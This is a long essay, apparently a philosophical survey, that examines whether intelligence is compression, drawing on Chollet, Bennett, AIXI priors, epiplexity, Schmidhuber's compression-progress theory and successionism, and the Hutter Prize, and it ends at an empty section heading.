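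The definition separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. When engineers train a neural network to play a game, the training algorithm is part of the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. A finished compressor is also a skill program. Its designers may have supplied everything it needs to compress English very well, and it may be unable to learn anything else. It might still adapt within its task, as a language model with fixed parameters does when it adjusts its predictions to the text it has just read. But a short code for English does not by itself show how efficiently any system learned.

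Chollet also denies that the simplest behaviour that worked in the past is the best preparation for the future. For example, suppose a program that labels points on a line is given two examples, −0.75 (False) and 0.15 (True). One of the shortest rules that fits them is "True if the number is above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and its correct label is True, this rule fails. A program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, though it is longer. Similarly, Chollet argues that a ten-year-old who had learned only the behaviour that would have won the most sweets so far would not be well educated.

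The example is easy to reverse, because if −0.1 were False, the short rule would be right and the longer program wrong. It also concerns compressing behaviour, whereas lossless compression of data keeps both points for later use. Under Solomonoff induction, the longer rule would still be available when the shorter one failed.

A better reply to Chollet is that code length can reward fast learning. In prequential coding, the learner has to encode each item before training on it, so every bad early prediction adds bits. Suppose two learners compress text to an average of three bits per character while learning and one bit afterwards, but the first takes 1,000 characters to learn and the second takes a million. Their early mistakes add 2,000 and two million bits respectively. The difference is large on a short text but a negligible share of the total on a very long one. Measuring compression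 on small amounts of unfamiliar data would therefore come closest to what Chollet has in mind.

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tried something similar on Chollet's own test, ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid into the second and apply it to a new grid. Their system, CompressARC, is a neural network with only 76,000 parameters that starts each puzzle untrained. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, with the answer left out, and uses that description to fill in the answer. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the prize for this family of puzzles, CompressARC took about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single graphics card.

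Liao and Gu suggest that minimising description length is a feasible alternative way to produce intelligence. CompressARC does show that this method can produce some generalisation from a handful of examples, an ability that Chollet says compression leaves out. But a typical person can solve most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without practice, and Chollet has since called ARC-AGI-1 the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible. In the same remark, which the blogger Simon Willison reposted in 2025, he says that passing the test shows only that a system has more than zero fluid intelligence.

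Chollet offers his definition as a practical guide for research, not as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all we intuitively mean by the word.

### The weakest hypothesis

Both AIXI and the minimum description length principle rely on Occam's razor. Bennett (2023) argues in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* that a learner should instead choose the weakest hypothesis that fits the evidence, meaning the one that rules out the least. A short hypothesis such as "all things are blue crabs" can rule out nearly everything, while a long one can rule out almost nothing. Bennett measures a hypothesis's weakness by counting the statements in a given language that contain it.

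In one of Bennett's examples, each of six complete descriptions of a situation is a set of letters. A learner knows the right answers to two questions, and two hypotheses pick out exactly those answers: "the description contains z" and "the description contains j and k". The first is shorter, but only two of the six descriptions satisfy it, while four satisfy the second. Someone who prefers short hypotheses chooses the first, but Bennett chooses the second.

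In his proof, he counts the larger tasks that the known examples could belong to. If *n* further decisions might matter, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of them. A hypothesis that allows *m* of these decisions covers 2ᵐ of the sets. If every task is equally likely, the hypothesis has a 2ᵐ/2ⁿ chance of generalising, which doubles with each additional decision it allows. With no evidence, the best hypothesis is the empty one, which contains no claims.

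Bennett also compared the two rules on binary addition and multiplication, with four bits of input and four of output. A program saw some of the 16 possible cases and had to find a hypothesis that reproduced all 16. The table gives the share of trials in which it succeeded.

| Cases seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
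| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypothesis did 1.1 to 5 times as well. The fivefold advantage comes from the row with the lowest success rates, 5% against 1%, so the results for 14 cases are better evidence.

A defender of Occam's razor will object to the assumption that all tasks are equally likely. Solomonoff and Hutter instead give simple environments more weight, and if simple rules are in fact more likely to hold, preferring short hypotheses can help. Bennett accepts that another rule may do better on selected tasks. But the defender has to argue that simple rules are more likely, because that is the point in dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, which rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, could draw on Bennett's argument here.

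The experiments are some evidence against the defender, since arithmetic follows simple rules and the weakest hypothesis still did best. But the evidence is limited, because Bennett measured length in a restricted logical language for describing eight bits, in which a rule may be long even if a computer program for it would be short. He also made the learner choose one hypothesis, whereas Solomonoff's method combines all those that fit the data.

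If Bennett is right, it is puzzling that simple theories so often succeed. Bennett (2024) answers in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that a hypothesis's length depends on the language used to express it. In a language with a separate symbol for every possible hypothesis, all hypotheses are equally short, so length cannot help choose between them. Real languages have limited vocabularies, and engineers and natural selection have shaped them to be versatile, so weak, widely applicable hypotheses tend to have short expressions. Short hypotheses therefore generalise well only because they are usually weak. Bennett compares this to the link between ambulances and deaths. People who travel by ambulance are more likely to die, but their injuries cause the deaths, not the ambulance.

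He supports his account of why languages develop this way with an argument from plausibility, not an experiment. If he is right, compression is still a usable sign of good generalisation when measured in a suitable language, but it has no effect of its own.

### A bad choice of computer

The language problem also affects AIXI, whose prior depends on which universal computer runs the programs. For Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction, changing the computer changes the results by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Leike and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, proves that no such bound holds for AIXI.

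Leike and Hutter show how to build a prior that makes AIXI obey almost any rule, however foolish. They take an ordinary prior and add one environment with about half of the weight. This environment behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the rule, but if the agent ever breaks the rule, it never receives any reward again. They call this a dogmatic prior because the threat of hell, meaning the permanent loss of reward, keeps the agent obedient. The agent never learns that the threat is empty, since it would observe the same things while obeying if the threat were real. It breaks the rule only if it expects almost no reward from obeying.

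Suppose the agent earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the rule gets only every third digit right. Random guessing would be right half the time. An AIXI with the dogmatic prior for this rule keeps scoring one in three, because under that prior any departure from the rule has a lower expected reward. Such an agent can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the Legg–Hutter measure. Leike and Hutter can also give an agent that does nothing a score close to the maximum by adjusting the measure instead of the prior.

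In their construction, the dogmatic agent is an almost perfect compressor even though it is close to the worst possible agent. While the agent obeys, the added environment and the ordinary prior assign the same probability to everything it observes. The dogmatic prior assigns the whole history slightly more than half that probability, and halving a probability adds one bit to a code. The dogmatic agent could therefore encode its entire history, however long, in at most one bit more than an agent with the ordinary prior would need for the same history.

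Other priors cause other failures. An "indifference prior" makes an agent with a limited lifetime regard every action as equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXI*tl*, the computable version of AIXI, from acting at all.

Hutter's supporters can answer that nobody would choose such a computer. Leike and Hutter call the computers in their proofs unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require that the chosen computer and a standard one be able to imitate each other with short programs, but someone then has to choose the standard. An earlier attempt to define a natural computer by averaging over how easily computers imitate one another failed because the average does not exist.

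Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Leike and Hutter describe a modified agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible whichever computer one uses. To do this, it takes exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It may also technically meet this guarantee after falling into a trap where no action brings much reward.

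None of this harms prediction itself. Even the dogmatic agent learns to predict the results of what it does, and AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it cares only about the next reward. The failure comes from acting on untested beliefs about what other actions would lead to, and a record of past observations doesn't contain that information, however well it is compressed.

### Limited time

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for the time needed to find a program or to run it, but a real observer has to care about both. A short program that predicts tomorrow's weather is useless to a forecaster if it takes a century to run.

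In cryptography, a pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can tell apart from coin tosses. A million digits made from a 256-bit seed have a low Kolmogorov complexity, since the program and the seed describe them completely. But an observer who doesn't have the seed can't compress them without an astronomical amount of time.

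Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, redefine information for observers with limited computing time. They consider only programs that run within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises the familiar two-part total:

length of the program + expected length of the data, given the program

The first part, epiplexity, is the structure the observer can learn, and the second, time-bounded entropy, is what still looks random to that observer. If secure pseudorandom generators exist, as cryptographers assume, their output has nearly the highest possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. This matches the intuition that the observer can learn nothing from it.

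Finzi and colleagues tested the distinction on cellular automata, simple rules that repeatedly update each cell in a row based on its own state and its neighbours'. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates from a random start. The models soon mastered rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, and then had nothing more to learn. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output is too chaotic for them to predict. On rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, they kept improving with more computing power and learned much more structure than they did from the other two rules. All three rules are about equally short, and an observer with unlimited time could compute their results exactly.

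The definition also makes sense of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the learning method can be described briefly, so by Kolmogorov's measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Yet its network acquired megabytes of information about openings, tactics and strategy. No actual player can deduce all of that from the rules, although an ideal observer could.

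Supporters of compression have little trouble accepting time limits. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) uses the length of the shortest program that produces some data within a given number of steps. As the number of steps rises, this length falls, sometimes suddenly, until it reaches the Kolmogorov complexity. A thesis about the best compression within a time limit is still a compression thesis. It is arguably a more plausible one, because success within a time limit depends on finding regularities quickly, while a mindless search through all programs would compress as well as anything could if it had unlimited time.

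One of Finzi and colleagues' experiments is harder to accommodate. They trained models on records of chess games in two formats, with the final position either after the moves or before them. The second format is harder because the model has to work out how a game might have reached a known position. Models trained on it predicted the data less well, and so compressed it less, but they acquired more structure. The researchers also report that reordering data can improve performance on other tasks even when it makes compression worse. Compression scores are therefore useful for comparing two systems given the same data in the same form, but they can mislead about which data teach a system more.

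### Detail that does not matter

People forget most of what they see, and this doesn't seem to make them less intelligent. A lossless compressor has to preserve every detail. A photograph of a million pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, takes up 24 million bits before compression. The answer to "Is there a cat in it?" takes only one bit, and a compressor is judged almost entirely on how well it encodes the rest.

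According to Finzi and colleagues, a typical dataset contains orders of magnitude more random content than learnable structure. Pure noise does little to weaken the compression thesis, however, because every compressor needs about the same number of bits to encode it. If two programs each use 900,000 bits on noise, the one with the shorter total has still found more of the structure. The noise makes their compression ratios look similar but does not change their ranking.

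Predictable but unimportant detail is a bigger problem. Suppose a driver's view contains ten million bits of foliage a minute and ten bits about traffic lights. A compressor that models leaves 0.1% better than its rival saves 10,000 bits a minute, and failing to model the lights loses it at most ten. It would compress the view better than its rival even without modelling the lights, but a car relying on it would crash.

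The main defence of lossless compression is that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Chollet, although a critic, supplies the argument for this by pointing out that children play games and absorb knowledge irrelevant to any decision they have yet faced, and that this prepares them for situations they could not have foreseen. A learner that kept only what was useful at the time would have discarded much of that knowledge. Requiring lossless compression also stops researchers from favouring a system by choosing which of its mistakes to ignore.

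A mind with limited memory has to discard something. Queloz and Beckmann describe a person of practical wisdom as someone who forms compressed representations of past moral predicaments that bring out what matters in a new one, rather than storing every detail. They count this as compression, and in ordinary language it is, but it is lossy, because nobody could recover the original predicaments from the representations.

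Someone could therefore revise the thesis to say that intelligence is good lossy compression. The revision needs a standard for which losses matter, and compression can't supply one. The designers of JPEG based theirs on what people notice in pictures. Wilkenfeld's account refers to "useful" information, Chollet's counts only experience relevant to a task, and in one version of Finzi and colleagues' measure, a model has to predict only an image's label. In each case the standard comes from someone's purposes, just as AIXI's rewards come from outside its predictor.

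### How much of the thesis survives

The objections most weaken the claim that intelligence simply is compression. None of them refutes the claim that compression is a useful measure of intelligence, though that claim usually needs a condition. The stenographer does not refute Sutskever's claim that sufficiently good compression requires understanding, because the stenographer compresses too little to test it. But the dogmatic agent shows that understanding in this sense does not guarantee sensible action.

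| Objection | What it damages | What survives it |
|---|---|---|
| A short code may capture only the notation | Identity, and sufficiency for ordinary compressors | Compression as necessary for understanding, and as a useful measure |
| A finished compressor may be unable to learn | Identity and sufficiency | Compression as necessary, and as a useful measure if the code length includes the cost of learning |
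| The weakest hypothesis generalises best | Identity, necessity and sufficiency, if all tasks are equally likely | A useful measure, in languages that express weak hypotheses briefly |
| A bad prior ruins AIXI's behaviour | Identity, and sufficiency for good action | Compression as necessary, and as a useful measure of prediction |
| Real observers have limited time | Any claim that relies on Kolmogorov complexity | All four claims, restated with a time limit; as a measure, only for systems given the same data in the same form |
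| Most detail is irrelevant | Identity, and the necessity of compressing everything | Prediction of what matters as necessary; a useful measure where the data consist largely of what matters |

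## The view that compression is good in itself

Two astronomers might predict the planets' positions equally well, one by knowing the law of the orbits and the other by looking up every position in an enormous table that someone else compiled. Many people would say that the first astronomer has something better, because she understands the planets. They might say so even if neither astronomer ever made another prediction. Someone who values compression for its own sake can explain this judgement by pointing out that the first astronomer's knowledge takes up far fewer bits.

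The objections to the compression thesis do not refute the view that compression is good in itself, since compression could have value in itself without being the same thing as intelligence. Support for the view comes from Schmidhuber's use of compression to explain why people enjoy science, art and jokes, and from philosophers since Leibniz who have counted simplicity and unity among the merits of a world or a body of knowledge.

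### Beauty and interest

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an observer who stores everything it perceives and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. The beauty of some data D, for this observer at time t, depends on the number of bits C that the observer then needs to encode them:

B(D, t) = −C(D, t)

In the text, Schmidhuber calls beauty "proportional" to the number of bits, but in all his examples fewer bits mean more beauty, so he intends the minus sign. One example is faces. An observer can remember many faces efficiently by storing a typical face once and then recording how each new face differs from it. Faces that are symmetrical or close to the typical one take few bits. Schmidhuber thinks this explains why many people prefer faces like their own, which they see in the mirror every day. He compares only patterns that the observer already regards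 as comparable, since without this restriction a blank wall would be more beautiful than any portrait.

A beautiful thing can still be boring. Schmidhuber defines interestingness as the rate at which beauty increases:

I(D, t) = dB(D, t)/dt

Interest is the number of bits the observer saves per unit of time by learning to encode the data better. The invented figures below show how beauty and interest can differ.

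| Experience | Bits needed at first | Bits needed an hour later | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting in a dark room | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Watching static on a screen | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Replaying a familiar song | 250,000 | 250,000 | 0 |
| Replaying a new song | 400,000 | 250,000 | 150,000 |

A dark room takes almost no bits to encode and static on a screen takes a great many, but both are boring because the observer cannot learn to encode either any better. Static is as surprising as a picture can be by Shannon's measure, since nobody can predict the next dot, so Schmidhuber rejects that measure as a guide to what people find interesting. A new song holds a listener's attention only until it becomes as familiar as an old one.

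In this theory, curiosity is the desire for compression progress. Whenever the observer finds a shorter encoding of its past data, it receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. A learning algorithm then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The observer therefore seeks things that it cannot yet compress but expects to learn to compress, and avoids things that would take too much effort to learn compared with the alternatives.

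Schmidhuber developed this rule to correct an earlier one. In 1990 he rewarded an artificial agent for making prediction errors, assuming it would learn from them. But an agent with this reward can get stuck watching static, where its predictions are always wrong and never improve. So in 1991 he began to reward improvement in the predictions instead.

### Science, art and jokes

Schmidhuber's clearest examples come from physics. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write, and it shortens the description of every falling apple anyone has observed. Einstein's general relativity shortened the description further because it explained small deviations from Newton's law. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large improvement of this kind a discovery.

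Schmidhuber thinks that artists do much the same thing. An artist combines familiar things so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the parts would separately, because the parts share a regularity that nobody had noticed. He made two such pictures, a woman's face and a butterfly beside a vase, and found simple geometric rules for them after hundreds of failed attempts. Most people looking at the face sense that its features fit together, though few can say what the rule is. He thinks the main difference between art and science is that a scientist has to state the new regularity formally, whereas someone looking at a picture may only feel that something has become simpler.

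Whether art is good therefore depends on the audience. Schmidhuber suggests that Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop songs because most listeners find its structure harder to detect, and that people who have studied its principles tend to like it more. Jokes join familiar ideas through an unexpected connection. He compares the laughter to his own grin while learning to juggle three balls, and to his daughter's when she first stood up.

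These examples are appealing, but they are weak evidence. Nobody has measured how many bits a listener's brain needs for a song, so a boring song can always be explained afterwards as too familiar or too strange. The account of jokes also leaves out what makes them funny, since it fits a proof that connects two distant branches of mathematics equally well, and such proofs rarely make people laugh. Schmidhuber does exclude pleasures with other sources from his claim, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song that reminds someone of a first kiss.

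He also proposes a proper test, in which people would try to predict sequences with hidden patterns and report how rewarding they found it. If he is right, the reward should be greatest when their predictions are improving fastest and vanish once they are perfect. He cites a related 2005 result by Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti, who explained some patterns in where people look by measuring how much each sight changes a viewer's beliefs. Their approach worked better than certain earlier methods. But their result concerns attention, and people also attend closely to things they don't enjoy.

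### A drive to compress

Schmidhuber calls the reward for compression progress "intrinsic" only because it arises inside the agent, unlike an external reward such as food or praise. This is different from saying that compression progress has intrinsic value. An engineer could give a robot vacuum cleaner an intrinsic reward for entering unfamiliar rooms, and nobody would conclude that doing so is good in itself.

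He builds curiosity into machines because he finds it useful. He writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems that someone else has set, not just to satisfy their curiosity. When success is rare and computing power is limited, an agent could waste a lot of time before discovering for itself that exploration helps. Making the agent curious from the start is quicker, and he reports that in his group's experiments curiosity could speed up the collection of external rewards. He acknowledges that he is ignoring cases in which curiosity does harm.

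In the 2008 paper, he comes closest to stating a value when he calls data "holy" and concludes that one should never throw them away if one can store them. His reason is again practical, since everything an agent can know about the world comes from its data. He estimates that a human brain could store about 100,000 bits for every second of a long life, roughly enough for a film of reasonable quality. He assumes 100 trillion connections between neurons, with half of them available for storage at six bits each, and a life of three billion seconds.

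Schmidhuber may have gone further in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, a page on the AI safety website Arbital, he proposed compression progress as the "best and most moral utility function" for an AI. A utility function scores outcomes, and an AI that has one tries to bring about the outcomes with the highest scores. If the page is accurate, he was recommending compression progress as the only value an AI would need.

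However, the page is critical of the proposal, which it presents as an example of a mistake. The other detailed account is also critical. It is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who objected from the audience that an AI could achieve this goal with pointless puzzles of its own making. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk he gave in 2016, he jokes that Schmidhuber had come up with "the one true utility function".

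There is little else to check them against. In *Singularity Summit 2009*, the science writer Razib Khan confirms that the talk took place and was about compression progress as the principle behind curiosity, art, science and humour. He calls it probably his favourite of the conference. He does not mention a goal for AI, but he wrote only a few sentences about the talk. The organisers' archive, MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, lists an audio recording of the talk but no transcript, though it has transcripts of some other talks.

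Part of the critics' account fits what Schmidhuber was writing at the time, when he wanted engineers to give machines this drive and expected science and art to result. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, also took him to imply that an AI with the drive might reproduce human curiosity and creativity. The word "moral" is harder to reconcile with the 2008 paper, which he revised in the year of the talk and which treats curiosity as an aid to other goals. The claim that he once called compression progress the most moral goal for an AI therefore rests on his critics' account.

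### Expected progress

The 2008 definition measures progress only after the observer has made it, so it doesn't help the observer decide what to study next. In May 2026, Herrmann and Schmidhuber redefined interestingness as the compression progress that an observer can expect. They focus on AI systems that improve themselves by inventing their own problems and learning from them. Such a system cannot try every problem, so it has to guess which ones are both new and learnable.

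Their main theorem concerns two-part codes, made up of a model and a residual. Suppose someone looks for better descriptions of some data by allowing the model to become more complex, one bit at a time. Usually the extra bit only moves information from the residual into the model, and the total stays the same. Occasionally the model captures a new regularity and the total drops. If *s* is the number of bits of complexity added since the last drop, then:

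chance of another drop ≈ 2⁻ˢ

Each extra bit without success halves the chance of further progress. After ten such bits the chance is about one in a thousand, and after twenty about one in a million, apart from a correction that depends on the length of the data. The size and number of earlier drops make little difference. A system choosing between two problems should therefore prefer the one on which it made progress more recently, even if it has made more total progress on the other.

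This result depends on an assumption about what kinds of data the world is likely to produce. The halving rule holds whether the data come from random typing or from randomly typed programs, as in Solomonoff's prior, but random programs produce more hidden structure. If the best description so far is 101 bits longer than the complexity already searched, Solomonoff's prior makes another drop about 100 times as likely as random typing does, and makes the expected saving about 2,500 times as large. Under a third prior, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run, an observer should expect almost no further progress, because they would probably have found any shorter description already.

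The theorem applies to searches that would take far too long on any physical computer. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ran every program up to a certain length in three simple programming systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. They ran about 120 million programs in a system that rewrites strings of letters, 34 million in a cellular automaton, and 2.3 billion in Brainfuck, a programming language with eight instructions, of which they used seven. For each output, they recorded how much shorter the shortest program that produced it became as they allowed more steps. In all three systems, the longer the search had gone without finding a shorter program, the less the program shortened afterward, on average.

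These programs were tiny, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that parts of nature behave differently. Living things and the weather seem to reveal new regularities at one level after another, so a long record of discoveries may be a better sign that more will follow than their theorem implies.

They offer interestingness as a rule for deciding where to spend effort, and do not say that compression progress is valuable in itself. They also point out that humans and AI systems know different things and learn in different ways, so what helps one make progress may not help the other. Someone who did value compression progress in itself therefore could not draw up a single list of worthwhile subjects for both.

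### The universe's next step

Schmidhuber also welcomes a future in which machines surpass humanity, so he is the most likely person to have combined successionism with valuing compression. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he said in a keynote speech at a United Nations summit on AI that humans would not remain the "crown of creation" but could still find beauty in being part of a grander process. He added that "the universe wants to make its next step towards high complexity."

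He made the same case in *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American. He predicts that self-replicating robot factories will transform the solar system and then, within a few hundred thousand years, the galaxy. He says humans will not play a significant role in spreading intelligence through the cosmos, "but that's OK", because human civilisation is one step on the universe's path towards higher complexity. In an interview from the same year, Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he says that he has been trying since the 1980s to build something that could replace him. He calls this the natural next step for mankind and a helping hand to the entire universe.

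These statements recommend complexity rather than compression. In Kolmogorov's sense, complexity is the opposite of compressibility, and a universe of pure noise would have the most of it. Schmidhuber presumably means the organised complexity of living things, since he compares the arrival of AI to the origin of life, but he does not define the word in any of the three statements. An admirer could try to connect complexity to compression by arguing that an organised and varied universe gives its inhabitants more regularities to discover, but Schmidhuber does not make that argument there.

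The idea of compression progress does seem to influence his predictions. In the essay he expects the machines to be curious and to reward themselves for solving new problems, and he expects some of them to remain fascinated with life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". This follows from his theory of interest, in which a subject stops being interesting once the observer can learn nothing more about it. But here he uses the theory to predict how the machines will behave, and it gives no reason to think their behaviour is good.

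In the essay, Schmidhuber expects a great variety of AIs with partly conflicting utility functions. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says that physics and the supply of resources will eventually determine which of these goals prevail. He has also written that the survivors will decide in hindsight what was moral. On that view, compression would count as good only if AIs with compression as a goal prevailed.

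His talk of what the universe "wants" does not show that greater complexity is good. If he means that complexity tends to increase, he is making a prediction, and a correctly predicted outcome can still be bad, as when a doctor foresees the next stage of a disease.

### Simple laws and rich worlds

Philosophers have made more direct claims about value. Leibniz argued in section 6 of his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686) that God chose the most perfect possible world, the one "simplest in hypotheses and the richest in phenomena". Leibniz also recognised, in the remark that Chaitin took up, that every possible world obeys some rule. A world's merit therefore has to depend on how simple its rule is and how much the rule produces.

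Leibniz needs both conditions, because simplicity alone would favour an empty world and richness alone might favour chaos. He compares the best world to a geometric curve that is easy to construct but has remarkable properties. A modern example is the Mandelbrot set, a shape that a few lines of code can draw and whose edge shows new detail at every magnification. In section 5, Leibniz also says that God's principal aim is the happiness of minds, as far as the general harmony allows, so he did not think that simple laws were all that mattered.

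The philosopher of science Michael Friedman applied a similar idea to human knowledge. In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), he argued that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. Before the kinetic theory of gases, for example, people had to accept separate laws about how gases expand, diffuse and absorb heat. The theory derives all these laws from the motion of molecules.

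Counting facts is difficult because anyone can join two laws with "and" and call them one. Philip Kitcher therefore proposed counting patterns of argument in *Explanatory Unification* (1981). For Kitcher, the best science derives as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns as possible. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that they restrict what can be derived from them. Otherwise a single pattern would be enough to derive everything: "God wanted this to happen, and whatever God wants happens." That pattern is short, but it fits any event equally well, so it does not help predict which event will occur, and a compressor using it would still have to record every event in full.

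Friedman and Kitcher were explaining what scientific understanding is. Their work supports a claim about value only with the further premise that understanding is good in itself. Thomas Hurka accepts this premise in *Perfectionism* (1993), which defends the view that a good life develops the capacities central to human nature. One of these capacities is theoretical reason, and Hurka ranks the knowledge it produces partly by how general it is and how much of a person's other knowledge it explains. On his view, someone who grasps a law and sees how a hundred facts follow from it is better off than someone who knows the same number of unrelated facts, even if neither ever uses what they know.

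Hurka comes closer than the others to saying that compression is good in itself, and his view explains the judgement about the two astronomers. But he values knowledge rather than short code length, so an elegant but false theory does not qualify, however neatly it sums up a person's evidence. He also values practical achievement and physical excellence. Because he derives all these goods from human nature, a successionist who wanted to use his theory would first have to explain why it should apply to machines.

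### The best case for valuing compression

Leibniz and Hurka both care about how much a simple principle covers, which the length of a code does not measure. An astronomer could shorten her encoding by burning most of her records, without understanding any more. A better measure is how many bits an observer's understanding saves compared with storing the same data uncompressed. Burning the records would reduce this number, observing another planet that obeys the same law would increase it, and adding incompressible noise would leave it about the same.

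With this measure, the case for valuing compression starts from the fact that people care about understanding, discovery and beauty for their own sake, and not only because they are useful. A mathematician who finds a proof on the last day of her life seems to have achieved something, even if nobody ever reads it. If Schmidhuber is right, all these goods involve someone finding a simpler way to represent something. It would be a strange coincidence if so many things we value shared this feature and it had nothing to do with their value. The value would also not depend on who did the compressing, so a discovery by a machine would be worth as much as the same discovery by a person.

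Some supporters might add that one principle is better than a long list of separate goods because it is simpler. This would be circular, since it assumes that simplicity is a merit, which is what they are trying to show. Simplicity may be a reason to believe a theory about planets, but it does not follow that only one kind of thing is valuable.

A more serious difficulty is that Schmidhuber's theory offers another explanation for the same evidence. If curiosity helps agents survive and solve problems, evolution would have made discoveries feel worthwhile whether or not they were valuable in themselves. People crave sugar because it once helped their ancestors survive, but nobody thinks this makes eating sugar good in itself. A supporter can reply that evolution also explains why people care about happiness and friendship, and most of us still value those after learning this. The reply is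 reasonable, but it only prevents the theory from counting against the value of compression and does not make the theory an argument for it.

Compression may also be only part of what makes these things good. The dying mathematician understands her proof and is presumably glad to have found it. A file compressor also saves bits, but it has nothing most people would recognise as understanding, and it feels no gladness. Someone who values compression in itself must either say that the compressor's savings have some value too or admit that the value depends on the mind in which the compression takes place.

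Few people have accepted the first option. One commenter in an online discussion of the 2009 talk reported an intuition that compressing data about the world is valuable in itself, though less valuable than other things. Hurka values unified knowledge as part of a good human life. Schmidhuber's writings on compression describe a drive, and his arguments for welcoming the machines appeal to complexity and the spread of intelligence.

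No successionist is known to have argued that AI should replace humanity because compression is good in itself. The position is a reconstruction that combines Hurka's view that unified knowledge is valuable, the link Chaitin and Schmidhuber draw between understanding and compression, and the successionists' expectation that machines will surpass us. None of these thinkers has defended the whole combination.

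## What the Hutter Prize has shown

If intelligence is compression, then the better a program compresses human knowledge, the more intelligent it should be. Since 2006, the Hutter Prize has paid programmers to compress an extract from Wikipedia into fewer and fewer bytes, in the hope that smarter compressors will be a path to artificial general intelligence.

### Compression and the Turing test

The reasoning behind the Hutter Prize is older than the prize itself. Mahoney argued in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999) that optimal text compression is harder than passing Alan Turing's test. In that test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

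In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney (2006) starts from the probabilities with which people produce different strings of words. People often say "recognize speech" and almost never say "reckon eyes peach", although the two sound alike. The full set of these probabilities, called L here, covers whole conversations as well as phrases. Mahoney explains that a machine with access to L could calculate how likely a person is to give a particular answer to a question by dividing the probability of the question followed by that answer by the probability of the question alone. If the machine then picked its answers with those probabilities, they would follow the same pattern as a person's, and the judge in a Turing test would have no basis for telling the two apart. An optimal compressor also needs L, because code lengths are shortest on average only when the model's probabilities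 match the true ones. It therefore already contains what a machine needs to pass the test.

The argument does not work in reverse, as Mahoney showed in 1999. Suppose people asked to describe roses say "red" 60% of the time and "thorny" 40% of the time, and the judge expects those proportions. A real person's answer gives the judge 0.97 bits of surprise on average. A machine that always says "red" gives only 0.74 bits, so a judge who picks the less surprising contestant picks the machine. But the machine assigns "thorny" a probability of zero, so as a compressor it would fail the first time the word appeared. A machine can therefore fool a judge without matching human probabilities, which means that by Turing's standard, good compression isn't necessary for intelligence.

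A bigger problem for the prize is that the argument is about perfect compression. It doesn't follow that a program 1% closer to perfection is any closer to holding a conversation. Predicting how an encyclopedia article continues is also different from predicting how a person would answer a stranger.

One objection is that people are intelligent but bad at compressing text. Mahoney replies that this is only because they can't reproduce probabilities exactly. The receiver must use the same probabilities as the sender to decode a message, but no two people assign the same ones, and one person's change from day to day. Computers can easily reproduce the probabilities, but they have difficulty telling likely sentences from unlikely ones, which people do without effort.

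### How well people predict English

Shannon's guessing experiments give a human standard for compression programs. The figure of about one bit per letter is the middle of a range from 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, for text in capital letters and spaces only. Shannon could give only a range because many different sets of probabilities could lead to the same guesses. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next character and also arrived at an upper limit of 1.3. Mahoney later simulated Shannon's game with models whose probabilities he knew, and settled on about 1. When he wrote in 1999, no compression program had reached 1.3.

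The prize's current record works out at 0.89 bits per character, well inside Shannon's range. This doesn't establish human-level prediction, because the two figures are based on different kinds of text. Shannon's text had no punctuation or lower-case letters, which Mahoney says add about 0.25 bits per character for good compressors. The prize's file is full of markup, much of which is easy to predict. In 2006 Mahoney noted that nobody had yet measured how well people predict this file. The Hutter Prize FAQ uses Shannon's lower bound to suggest that people might get it down to 75 MB, about a third less than the record.

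### The rules

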